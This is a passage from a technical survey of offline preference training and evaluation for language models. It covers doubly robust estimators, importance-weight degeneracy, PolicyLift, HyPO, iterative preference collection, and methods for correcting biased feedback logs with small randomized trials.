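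Overlap is harder to arrange. If an experiment draws from 10,000 comments, P_R is 1/10,000 for each comment and zero for every other text, but a language model gives those other texts nearly all its probability. Lin and colleagues expect the overlap condition to matter little in practice, but in their experiments they replace the known P_R with probabilities from a language model fine-tuned on the same texts. The guarantee for a wrong reward model requires correct assignment probabilities, so it no longer strictly applies.

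They trained Llama 2 7B on two datasets. One contains social media comments that annotators labeled as hate speech or not. The other contains short texts about the 2019–2020 Hong Kong protests, assembled from randomly chosen passages. After reading a text, people rated from 0 to 100 how far the US should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 then compared outputs on 2,000 prompts per dataset. It agreed with human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but neither rate was much better than chance. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first method won, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points.

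| Comparison | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| CPO against fine-tuning only | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| CPO against reward model only | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| DR-CPO against fine-tuning only | 52.4% | 47.7% |
| DR-CPO against reward model only | 56.0% | 48.2% |
| DR-CPO against CPO | 51.8% | 44.1% |

The gains are small. On the Hong Kong texts, adding a reward model made the results worse. Those ratings are hard to predict, and a poor reward model adds noise even when it adds no bias.

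To test robustness to confounding, Lin and colleagues reversed the sign of every Hong Kong rating before training the reward model, so that it learned to rate the least persuasive texts highest. The method that relies on the reward model alone got worse, losing 54.6% of 600 comparisons to its unconfounded version. DR-CPO improved, winning 54.4%, and the researchers leave the reason to future work. The reversed reward model may predict negative ratings for every text. The improvement would then be little evidence of robustness, because the difference between actual and predicted ratings would be positive for nearly every text, making the weighted part of DR-CPO behave more like plain CPO, the better method on this dataset.

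### Doubly robust training on pairs

Most preference data consist of pairs. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate the probability that a response from the target policy beats one from the reference policy, which is the model that wrote both responses in the data. Let ĝ(x, y, y′) be the predicted probability that y beats y′, and let Z be 1 if y₁ won and 0 if y₂ did. Each comparison contributes

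½ Σₐ E_{y∼π}[ĝ(x, y, yₐ)] + ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] [Z − ĝ(x, y₁, y₂)]

The first term uses the preference model to compare new responses with each of the two logged ones. The second term corrects that model with the actual vote, which it counts twice, as a win for one response and a loss for the other. The weights w have the reference policy in the denominator. Developers using public datasets often have to estimate that policy, so the weights can be wrong, as can the preference model.

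Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO) trains a policy to maximize this estimate, with the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. The bound includes the product of the errors in the reference policy and the preference model, so two errors of 10% contribute about 1%. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, their bound for reinforcement learning includes the full error of the reward model, and their bound for DPO includes the full error of the reference policy. The theorems assume that the weights are bounded by a constant, which is a form of the coverage condition also used in the theory of DPO.

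An experiment with movie reviews tested the estimator against a known win rate. A sentiment classifier supplied the votes, and a model trained to write positive reviews beat its reference model 68.1% of the time. The researchers then replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned, or both. Across 500 simulations, the error fell substantially with more data when at least one of the two was correct. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

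Xu and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues, with GPT-4o as the judge. On summaries, where the available reference model matched the data poorly, DRPO won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO. On dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry model beat reinforcement learning 57% of the time and was about level with DPO, while DRPO with a more flexible preference model did better.

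The researchers cap the weights to keep training stable, but this also limits how much the weights can correct errors in the preference model. The correction falls short on responses that the new policy favors far more than the old one does, which is where a developer needs it most.

### Why weights fail on long text

A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. Suppose that at every token the old model gives each of two words a probability of 50%, and the new model gives them 61% and 39%. The ratios are 1.22 and 0.78, and the squared ratio averages 1.0484 under the old model. If the tokens are independent, the squared weight of a 200-token response averages 1.0484²⁰⁰, or about 12,700.

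The usual measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

(Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

which is roughly the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision. The weights average 1, so for a large log it is about n divided by the average squared weight. A million logged responses of 200 tokens are therefore worth about 58. At 400 tokens, the developer would need about 300 million responses for the equivalent of one.

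A typical weight in this example is only about 0.007, and the average of 1 comes from rare responses with enormous weights. Most logs of realistic size contain too few of these responses, so the importance-weighted estimate is usually far too low. The correction in the doubly robust estimator is then nearly zero, and the direct method's errors remain. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes this problem and confirms it in a simulation.

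Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, measured the problem on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with five policies and GPT-5 scores as the ground truth. The raw effective sample size could fall below 1% of the log. For a clone of the logging model, it should have been 100% but was 26%, because recomputing the probability of a stored text was unreliable. Importance weighting ordered pairs of policies correctly 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. The direct method, here scoring new responses with a calibrated AI judge, ordered 94% correctly, and adding the weights to make it doubly robust did not improve it.

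Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80%, but ranking accuracy reached only 47%. A developer could get a perfect effective sample size by setting every weight to 1, but would then be estimating the old model's value. The log lacked responses of the kind the new models write. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking how many logged responses fall in the range typical of the target policy, and relying on weights only if at least 70% do. For the policies that differed meaningfully from the logging model, between 19% and 49% did.

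The problem also occurs with weights that aren't based on token ratios. Under best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and returns the highest-scoring one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) weights stored responses by their rank instead of their probability. On a set of mathematics problems, the effective sample size still fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

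One alternative is to compare meanings instead of exact wordings. Xiang and colleagues convert responses into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. They then weight the rated old responses so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's responses as closely as possible. These weights go into the doubly robust formula. In their tests, this method was more accurate than using probability ratios. But the weights always sum to 1, even if no old response resembles the new ones, so the method can correct the reward model's estimate using errors the reward model made on quite different texts.

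Another approach is to evaluate a coarser decision. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats each turn of a health coach as a choice of tool and style, and ignores the exact wording. At most 0.29% of the importance weights reached the cap of 50. The result applies to a new rule for choosing tools and styles, as long as the coach still writes the text for each choice as it did before.

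### Choosing among the old model's answers

Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, base their method, PolicyLift, on this condition. It improves on the old system without evaluating any text the old system could not have written.

First, PolicyLift trains a network to sort logged responses into a few groups, or codes (eight in the experiments). The training favors codes that predict the outcome, appear across many kinds of prompt, and are similar in size. Second, for a given prompt, it predicts the outcome of each code and selects the one with the best prediction among those the old system uses with probability at least τ, set at 3%. Third, it runs the old system on the prompt until a response with the selected code appears, then shows that response to the user.

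In the earlier example without the memory, the codes might be "brief" and "detailed". Detailed answers satisfy 70% of users, so PolicyLift would select that code and need five draws on average to get a detailed answer. The 70% is an average over different texts. Perhaps three quarters of the old model's detailed answers are clear instructions, which satisfy 80% of users, and one quarter are rambling background, which satisfies 40%. Drawing from the old system until a detailed answer appears produces the two kinds in the same proportions as in the log, so the deployed value is also 70%.

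Let μ(a | x) be the probability that the old system writes response a, and μ_C(c | x) the probability that its response has code c. The first accepted response is a with probability μ(a | x)/μ_C(c | x), which is how often a occurs among logged responses with code c. The value estimated for the code therefore applies exactly to the text that users see.

A developer who instead asked another model for detailed answers would lose this guarantee. If that model wrote only rambling background, satisfaction would be 40%, below the old system's 54%. Schweisthal and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation where outcomes depend heavily on the text within a code. Repeated sampling improved on the old policy by 0.62, as predicted, while three other ways of turning codes into responses did worse than the old policy by 2.0 to 2.2.

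This method requires extra computation. A code with probability p takes 1/p draws on average, or up to 33 at the 3% threshold. In the test with movie descriptions below, the researchers stop after 20 draws and then use an ordinary response from the old system. A code at the threshold would fail to appear within 20 draws 54% of the time, and most of the improvement would be lost.

The table shows the average improvement over the old policy on three benchmarks, for PolicyLift and for versions with simpler codes. The units differ between columns.

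| Codes | Synthetic data | Headlines | Movie descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLift | 0.158 | 0.048 | 0.133 |
| Trained only to predict outcomes | 0.155 | 0.006 | 0.150 |
| Clustered by similarity | 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.090 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.012 |

The most realistic test used movie descriptions. A language model wrote a sentence about a film for each user, and a simulator trained on real ratings predicted the user's reaction. PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236, close to the results of two methods that were also given the instruction that produced each sentence.

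The headline test is less convincing. The article excerpts come from the Upworthy archive, but a language model wrote the headlines, a formula set the rewards, and the learner receives numerical clues to each headline's strategy. Random codes did almost as well as PolicyLift in this test. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that codes with no information about the outcome cannot improve on the old policy, so part of the gain probably has another source.

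PolicyLift cannot produce anything that the old system never writes, and it does not choose among responses with the same code. In the example, it would still give rambling background a quarter of the time. If the old system answers nearly every prompt in the same way, PolicyLift has little to choose from. On synthetic data where one code dominated each type of prompt, even perfect codes improved the value by only 0.044. A developer cannot use this method to find out whether a new model writes better answers than the old one ever did. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the log does not identify the value of answers the old model never writes.

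The guarantee also assumes that the log records every confounder. If the old model has stored which users are experts but the log omits this, detailed answers appear to satisfy 75% of users, and PolicyLift would select them for everyone, with a predicted gain of 15 points. Satisfaction would actually stay at 60%, and each answer would require several extra draws.

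## Training on old comparisons and new responses

PolicyLift only selects among responses the old model already writes. Preference training changes the model, so it can raise the probability of responses that nobody has judged. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when this can go wrong. It compares DPO, which uses only the logged responses, with reinforcement learning, which also samples new ones from the model as it changes. The two methods differ in how much of the range of possible responses the log must cover.

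### Global and local coverage

In this analysis, the reference model π_ref, from which training starts, also wrote the logged responses. Global coverage means that a single constant C_glo satisfies

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every prompt x, every response y and every policy π. Since some policy always answers with y, the reference model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Local coverage sets the same kind of limit, C_loc, but only for policies within a given Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the reference model.

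Suppose the only possible responses are a, b and c, and the reference model writes them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of the time. Then C_glo is 100, because a policy that always writes c makes it 100 times as probable as the reference model does. A policy within a KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference model can write c at most about 12% of the time, so C_loc at that radius is about 12.

Let e be the mean squared error of the learned rewards, measured on the reference model's responses. Song and colleagues prove that the value lost relative to the best policy is at most of the order C_glo√e for DPO and C_loc√e for reinforcement learning. The bounds include these constants because the new policy can produce responses with wrong learned rewards up to C times as often as the reference model does. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, however small e is.

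### Two policies with the same loss

Now suppose that the log compares only a with b, and that a wins two thirds of the time. With β = 1, a policy fits these votes perfectly if it makes a twice as probable as b. Two very different policies do so:

| Policy | a | b | c | Average DPO loss | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.693 | 0 |
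| Mostly a | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.637 | 0.20 |
| Mostly c | 6% | 3% | 91% | 0.637 | 3.89 |

The DPO loss contains the ratio of the probabilities of responses a and b, but no term for response c. Reinforcement learning samples from the current policy. When that is the last policy, 91% of the samples are c, and the penalty for drifting from the reference model is large. If the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for a and 0 for b, the policy that mostly produces a has a higher penalized reward than the last policy unless the reward model scores c above about 5.

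But the reward model has no data on c either, so it could give c a score of 6. Song and colleagues therefore assume that its scores lie between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The KL divergence of the trained policy is then at most 2R/β. DPO has no such limit because its implied reward, a log-ratio of probabilities, can take any value.

This bound on the divergence can be loose. With R = 1 and β = 0.1 it is 20, but no policy in the example has a divergence from the reference model greater than ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Every policy therefore lies within the radius, so local coverage is the same as global coverage and the theorem does not imply any advantage for reinforcement learning.

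An equal loss also doesn't mean that DPO will end at the bad policy. If each response had its own adjustable score, training on a and b would leave c's score unchanged, and its probability would stay near 1%. But a language model's responses share parameters, so training on some changes the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three equally likely responses and two features. The first response has only the first feature, the second has only the second, and a mixed response has half of each. Suppose the log compares the first response with the mixed one, and the mixed one wins two thirds of the time. DPO with β = 1 then moves the probabilities to 14% for the first response, 29% for the mixed one and 57% for the second, which nobody judged.

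The winner's probability has fallen from 33% to 29%. Song and colleagues offer this to explain why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected responses less probable. The extrapolation is right if users like the second feature in any amount, but not if they like it only in moderation.

### Adding unlabeled samples to DPO

HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues propose, keeps the DPO loss and adds the missing penalty. Each training step has four parts:

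1. Draw a batch of logged comparisons and compute the DPO loss.
2. Let the current model write new responses to the prompts, without asking anybody to judge them.
3. For each new response, compute log π(y | x) × [log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))], treating the bracket as a fixed number.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the sum of these terms.

If the model writes a response far more often than the reference model would, the bracketed term is large and the update makes the response less probable. On average, these updates follow the gradient of the KL divergence. In the example, most samples from the last policy in the table would be c, for which the bracketed term is ln 91 ≈ 4.5. The bracketed term is a sum over tokens, whereas importance weights are products over tokens and so become very large on long text.

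Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using two small Pythia models and three training runs each. GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 46.4% of the time for the smaller model, against 42.2% for DPO, and 50.5% against 44.4% for the larger one. HyPO also had a lower KL divergence than DPO, at 27 against 45 for the smaller model and 49 against 69 for the larger one. HyPO still won less often than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method, which needs a reward model and another network.

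For general chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares answers with its own, the length-corrected win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with follow-up questions, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. This pattern fits a penalty that prevents damage from drift but provides no information about whether c is good, since nobody judges the new responses.

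An independent test in *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared HyPO with DPO by training two 8-billion-parameter models on the UltraFeedback comparisons. For one model, HyPO achieved an AlpacaEval win rate of 18.1%, compared with 14.2% for DPO, but for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the two methods tied at 27.9%.

### Buying new comparisons

We can learn about c only if somebody judges it. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) start from logged comparisons and collect new ones in batches. In each round they fit a reward model to all the comparisons so far and derive the best policy from it. That policy writes one response to each new prompt, a second policy writes another, and people choose between the two.

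The choice of the second policy depends on the log. Xiong and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and measure how uncertain the data leave a feature difference v by

√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ = λI + Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ

Here vᵢ is the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and λ is a small constant. Suppose a log has 10,000 comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in length, and none of responses that differ in whether they cite sources. The uncertainty about length is then 1/√10,000, or 0.01. To get the same uncertainty about citing sources, the developer needs 10,000 new comparisons in which only one response cites sources. Without the log, the developer would need 20,000 new comparisons to cover both features.

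In the simpler version of the method, the reference model serves as the second policy. Xiong and colleagues must then assume that the log is informative about the features that separate the best policy from the reference model, and that it is about as large as the planned set of new comparisons. They consider this realistic, since Meta combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million new ones for Llama 2. The other version chooses the second policy so that its responses differ from the first policy's in the most uncertain directions, within a limit on the KL divergence. It needs on the order of d²/ε² new comparisons to come within ε of the best policy, however informative the log is.

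Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to give that credit in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. Their method is unrelated to HyPO, despite its name. In each round, a person compares one response from the current policy with one from a sampling policy, such as a mixture of earlier policies. The algorithm applies the DPO loss to all the new comparisons and to γ comparisons drawn from the log. An extra term lowers the probability of responses typical of the sampling policy, so the model generates other responses more often.

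Their analysis has no coverage condition. It counts the feature directions in which the log contains too little variation, d_hyb, and bounds the lost value after T new comparisons by a multiple of

√(d × d_hyb / T)

Without the log, no method can guarantee better than the order of √(d²/T). If there are 100 features and the log covers 25 of them poorly, the formula therefore suggests that training with the log needs only a quarter as many new labels. The log can help even if it contains no response that the best policy would write, because comparisons between two mediocre answers still show which features people like.

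The formula understates the loss, though. It predicts no loss if the log covers every direction, because d_hyb is then 0, but any finite log leaves some error. The proof drops the well-covered directions, but each of them still contributes at least a constant when γ is proportional to T, as the proof assumes. It is safer to count the saving as in the example above, where 10,000 useful old comparisons replace about 10,000 new ones. Bose and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation with 100 features and 500 logged comparisons. The method came closer to the best policy than rival methods that used the same total number of comparisons.

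New labels are also more useful if the developer collects them in several batches. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), training on a first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the next responses it writes are more informative. Let C be a coverage constant for the features, R the farthest the target's parameters can lie from the starting model's, and ε the desired precision. In the worst case, a learner limited to the starting model's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. A learner that samples new responses after each batch needs on the order of R²/ε² or C ln(R/ε), whichever is larger. With C = 1,000, R = 6 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons against about 4,100, ignoring constant factors. Both learners need a first batch of around C comparisons.

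### New responses with old judgments

A developer can also sample new responses and score them with a reward model trained on the log, instead of asking people about them. Xiong and colleagues' main experiment allows a rough comparison of the two strategies. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from HH-RLHF and used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human judges. The table gives the trained models' average scores, which also come from UltraRM-13B.

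| Method | Labels from the judge | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the log | 77,000 old | 2.15 |
| New responses, scored by a reward model fitted to the log | old only | 2.59 |
| New responses, labeled by the judge in three rounds | 25,000 old, 52,000 new | 2.67 |

New responses without new labels accounted for 0.44 of the total improvement of 0.52. But the log in this experiment had no labeling bias, because the same judge labeled it and graded the final models. A reward model fitted to such a log makes random errors but no systematic ones that it could pass on to the final models.

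In the landlord example, a reward model trained on a log of which responses users copied favors the finished letter over the advice they liked better, so each round of sampling and training produces more letters. New responses improve coverage, but their scores are still based on the old copying data. The developer therefore also needs new judgments, for example from a random sample of users.

Even then, the algorithms above would use the new judgments badly, because they pool them with the old ones. Their theorems assume that every label, old or new, follows the same Bradley-Terry model with the same rewards. If the letter wins 60% of 10,000 logged comparisons because of a bias and 40% of the new, unbiased ones, the developer would need more than 10,000 new comparisons before the letter lost the majority of the pooled data. The algorithms would not collect that many, because they look for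 uncertain directions, and 10,000 logged comparisons make this one count as well covered. Hidden confounding in the log has the same effect.

Kim and colleagues' method assumes that labels follow the true preferences exactly. They note that if the source of the labels has other preferences, the model converges to those instead.

### Offline, partly online and online training compared

Recent experiments measure how much it helps to refresh the responses when the source of the labels stays the same. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model that generates the responses received the newest weights. Offline training uses responses from the starting model throughout, online training updates the generating model after every step, and semi-online training updates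 it every 5 to 100 steps.

For mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, accuracy on the Math500 test was 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline training, 58.9% with an update every 100 steps and 58.7% with an update at every step. For chat prompts, where a fixed reward model ranked the responses, the AlpacaEval win rate with GPT-4o as judge was 39.4% after offline training, 61.1% with an update every 10 steps and 62.8% with an update at every step. Refreshing the responses occasionally therefore worked about as well as refreshing them at every step, which matters to a company whose new labels arrive in batches.

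Li and Khashabi, by contrast, call the difference between the two kinds of data minimal. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that the difference depends on the model. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates in percent. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because judges and training differ between studies.

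| Study and model | Before training | Other models' responses | Own responses, sampled once | Own responses, refreshed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0 | – | 39.4 | 62.8 |
| Li and Khashabi, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | – |
| Li and Khashabi, Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 44.5 |
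| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | about 19 |
| Sun and colleagues, Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Li and Khashabi use "on-policy data" to mean responses that the starting model wrote once, before training, which Lanchantin and colleagues would call offline. The finding of little difference therefore concerns the source of the responses in a fixed dataset, while the large gains come from updating the model that writes them as training proceeds. Sun and colleagues' refreshed models also had a second round of training, but a second round on other models' responses raised Llama-3 only from 27.7% to 27.8%.

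Zephyr and Phi-2 did better with other models' responses than with their own. Sun and colleagues argue that a model needs diverse examples early in training and high-quality ones later. Coverage may explain the result in a similar way, since a weak model rarely writes a good answer, and comparing its poor ones reveals little about what a good one looks like. Zephyr did best when it trained on other models' responses first and then on its own, rising from 8.1% to 20.8% after the first stage and 33.3% after the second. A company's log may not work as well for the first stage, because its responses usually come from the company's own older model rather than a pool that includes stronger models.

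Mixing the two sources may also help. Li and Khashabi drew half of the responses from the existing dataset and half from the starting model, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. The win rates were 29.4% for Llama and 20.6% for Tulu, higher than with either source alone or with HyPO. For Llama, the model's own responses helped more on mathematics and coding, by 6 to 7 points, while other models' responses helped more on creative writing and recommendations, by about 3 points. The 3-point difference could easily be noise, since each category is a small part of a benchmark with 805 prompts.

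Training on refreshed responses can also make a reward model's faults worse. In the chat experiment of Lanchantin and colleagues, answers grew longer during training because the reward model favored length. The model trained online on chat also fell from 47.4% to 35.0% on Math500, a loss that its AlpacaEval score does not reflect. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO improved on the starting model but online DPO barely did. It explains that online training keeps optimizing against the reward model and so amplifies its biases, whereas offline training uses the scores only once, to label a fixed dataset. This explanation is incomplete, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used an outside reward model and saw large gains.

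All these comparisons of fixed and refreshed responses used training labels from reward models or answer-checking programs. The comparisons therefore measure the value of new responses under a given judge, but not how much new human judgments would add. To measure that, a developer could have a reward model trained on the logged feedback and randomly chosen users each label the same new responses, train one model on each set of labels, and compare the two models in a randomized trial.

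## Correcting a large biased sample with a small randomized one

A developer with a large log of human feedback can run a small randomized trial to measure how biased the log is. Statisticians designed most of the methods for combining these two data sources for use in medicine, schooling and online markets, and Jin and Syrgkanis have since tried such combinations on language models.

### Experimental grounding

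Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, fit an effect on the log, measure its error in the trial, and apply the correction to people outside the trial. To translate this to language models, suppose that users choose between an old and a new model and then approve or disapprove of the answer. Let x be whatever the log records about the user and the prompt, and let Y be 1 if the user approves. The new model's apparent advantage in the log is

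ω(x) = E[Y | new model, x] − E[Y | old model, x]

Its true advantage, τ(x), is the gap we would see if chance decided which model these users got. The two differ by the effect of hidden confounding:

η(x) = τ(x) − ω(x)

The developer first fits ω on the log with any regression method, which gives an estimate ω̂. In the trial, each user gets the new model with a known probability e. Let Zᵢ be 1 if user i got the new model and 0 otherwise. The developer multiplies each user's Yᵢ by

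qᵢ = Zᵢ/e − (1 − Zᵢ)/(1 − e)

With e = 1/2, approval of the new model counts as 2, approval of the old model as −2, and disapproval of either as 0. Among users with the same x, these values average τ(x), so qᵢYᵢ − ω̂(xᵢ) is a noisy measurement of the log's error. The developer fits a line to these measurements by choosing θ to minimize

Σᵢ [qᵢYᵢ − ω̂(xᵢ) − θᵀxᵢ]²

and then estimates the new model's advantage for any user in the log as τ̂(x) = ω̂(x) + θ̂ᵀx.

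Suppose x is the length of the prompt. In the log, the new model leads by 4 points on 100-word prompts, 8 points on 500-word prompts and 15 points on 2,000-word prompts. In the trial, which has no prompts above 500 words, it leads by 2 points at 100 words and 4 points at 500. The logged lead is therefore 2 points too high at 100 words and 4 points too high at 500. Extending a line through these two errors gives an error of 11.5 points at 2,000 words, so the corrected lead there is 3.5 points.

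The result at 2,000 words depends entirely on that line. Kallus and colleagues assume that η has a simple form, such as a linear one, with few enough parameters for the trial to determine. If the bias instead levels off at 4 points beyond 500 words, the true lead at 2,000 words is 11 points, and a trial with only shorter prompts cannot show whether it levels off. They defend the assumption by noting that zero bias is also a linear function, so their method assumes less than the usual claim that the log records every confounder. The true advantage τ can also have any shape, since only η has to be simple.

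Two other conditions matter for chatbots. The trial must contain enough variety to estimate every coefficient, so a trial with only English prompts cannot show how the bias changes with language. Taking part must also not change people's judgments, though it might if they know they are testing a product.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on the first-grade test scores of 4,218 pupils from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which randomly assigned pupils to small or regular classes. A random 10% to 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils served as the trial. The artificial log contained the remaining pupils in regular classes but only the lower-scoring half of those in small classes, which made small classes look less effective than they were. The log also included urban and suburban pupils, who were not in the trial, and the researchers hid the location variable. Their corrected estimates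 were consistently closer to the experimental outcomes than estimates from the log or the trial alone.

This test uses real data with artificial confounding that suits the method. Removing the better half of the scores lowers the average for small classes by a similar amount for most kinds of pupil, which a linear correction can easily fix. The bias may be more irregular when users choose a model because it suits their work.

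The correction is also as noisy as the trial. With 100 users and approval near 50%, the average of qᵢYᵢ has a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for the plain difference in approval rates between two groups of 50. Grounding therefore requires a fairly large trial, especially if the developer wants to extrapolate a slope.

### The best weight on a biased log

If the developer wants only one number, such as the new model's overall approval rate, this kind of correction is no better than using the trial alone. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021) point out in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* that the estimated bias is then the trial's estimate minus the log's, so adding it to the log's estimate gives back the trial's. To benefit from the log, the developer has to accept some of its bias.

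Let T be the trial's estimate, with variance v_T, and let L be the log's estimate, with variance v_L and bias b. The average (1 − λ)T + λL has a mean squared error of

(1 − λ)²v_T + λ²(v_L + b²)

A larger λ reduces the trial's noise but adds bias. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight on the log:

λ* = v_T / (v_T + v_L + b²)

At this weight the squared error is (1 − λ*)v_T, so λ* is also the proportion by which the log reduces it.

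Suppose the trial has 100 labels and approval is 50%. Then v_T is 0.25/100, so the standard error is 5 points. With a very large log, v_L is close to zero. If the log's bias is 5 points, b² equals v_T and the best weight on the log is one half. This halves the squared error, reducing the typical error from 5 points to 3.5. If the bias is 20 points, the best weight on the log is 0.06, and using the log reduces the squared error by only 6%.

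The formula also implies that a very large log with bias b is worth 0.25/b² trial labels. That is 2,500 labels for a bias of 1 point, 100 for 5 points and about 6 for 20 points, whether the log has a million entries or a billion.

The developer doesn't know b, and the only evidence about it is the difference between L and T, which has a standard error of 5 points because T does. A true bias of 5 points would produce a statistically significant difference in only 17% of such trials, and no bias would do so in 5%. To detect the 5-point bias 80% of the time, the trial would need about 785 labels. The log would then still be worth only 100 labels, and its best weight would be 11%. A trial with 100 labels would detect a 20-point bias 98% of the time, but a log with that much bias would barely improve the estimate.

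### What no method can achieve

A cleverer test would not remove this difficulty. Chen and colleagues ask how small any method can keep its worst-case squared error if the developer knows only that the bias is at most B. Up to a constant factor, the answer is

v_Tv_L / (v_T + v_L) + min(v_T, B²)

The first term is the variance from pooling two unbiased estimates, and the second is the error added by possible bias. A simple rule achieves this limit. If B is smaller than the trial's standard error (5 points in the example), the developer pools the two sources as if there were no bias, and otherwise ignores the log.

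Chen and colleagues also give a method that doesn't need B. It estimates the bias as the difference between the log's average and the trial's, moves that estimate toward zero by a few standard errors, and subtracts the remainder from the log's average. Suppose approval is 50% in a trial with 100 labels and 62% in a very large log, and the method moves the estimate by two standard errors, or 10 points. It then treats 2 of the 12 points as bias and returns 60%. Chen and colleagues prove that the method does as well as one that uses B, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors matter with only 100 labels, since the method would leave most of an 8-point bias uncorrected.

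Confidence intervals are even harder to improve than estimates. A developer who can safely assume a bias of at most 2 points can report the estimate from a very large log plus or minus 2 points, instead of the trial's plus or minus 9.8. But Chen and colleagues prove that the developer can't justify such an interval from the data alone. If the developer can't rule out a bias as large as the trial's standard error, any interval that remains valid for every possible bias can be shorter than the trial's by at most a constant factor, even if the log happens to be unbiased. Combining the data can therefore improve an estimate even when the developer can't show that it did.

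The best weight also depends on the purpose. Squared error treats all mistakes alike, but a company deciding whether to launch a model cares about regret, the value it loses by making the wrong choice. *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice* (2021) compares ways of weighting several studies of a policy. It finds that regret is lower when the weights allow more variance and less bias than the weights that minimize worst-case squared error. The log should therefore count for somewhat less in a launch decision than in an estimate.

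### A log of the old model only

The log often contains only the old model's responses, because the company has not released the new model yet. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Experimental and Historical Data for Policy Evaluation*, study this case with ridesharing companies in mind, whose experiments usually last no more than two weeks. The new model's approval rate has to come from the trial, but the old model's rate can come from the trial, the log or a mixture of the two.

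They first adjust the history for differences in the mix of users. The remaining bias b is the difference between how the same kind of user judges the old model in the history and in the trial. They estimate b by the observed difference b̂ and insert b̂² into the formula for the best weight. This can give the history too much weight, because noise in the trial can make the bias look smaller than it is. Their "pessimistic" version therefore replaces b̂² with (|b̂| + U)², where U is a margin of error for b̂.

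The table shows how each rule changes the squared error of the estimated approval rate for the old model, compared with using the trial alone. It assumes 100 trial labels for the old model, approval near 50%, a very large history and a U of 9.8 points.

| Bias of the history | Bias known | Bias estimated | Pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −100% | −53% | −15% |
| 5 points | −50% | −22% | −10% |
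| 10 points | −20% | +18% | −2% |
| 15 points | −10% | +24% | +2% |
| 20 points | −6% | +18% | +3% |

Estimating the bias removes more than half of the possible gain at 5 points and turns the gain into a loss at 10. The pessimistic version almost never does harm, but it gains little. Li and colleagues' theory predicts the same pattern: the ordinary version does well when the bias is very small or very large, and the pessimistic version is safer in between. In their simulation based on ridesharing data, with a 30-day experiment and 30 to 90 days of history, the pessimistic version beat the experiment alone at every bias they tried.

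Biases in this difficult range occur in practice. On Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes on unchanged pairs of models rose by 8 points between 2023 and 2024. With 100 labels, the ordinary version of the method stops helping when the bias is about that large.

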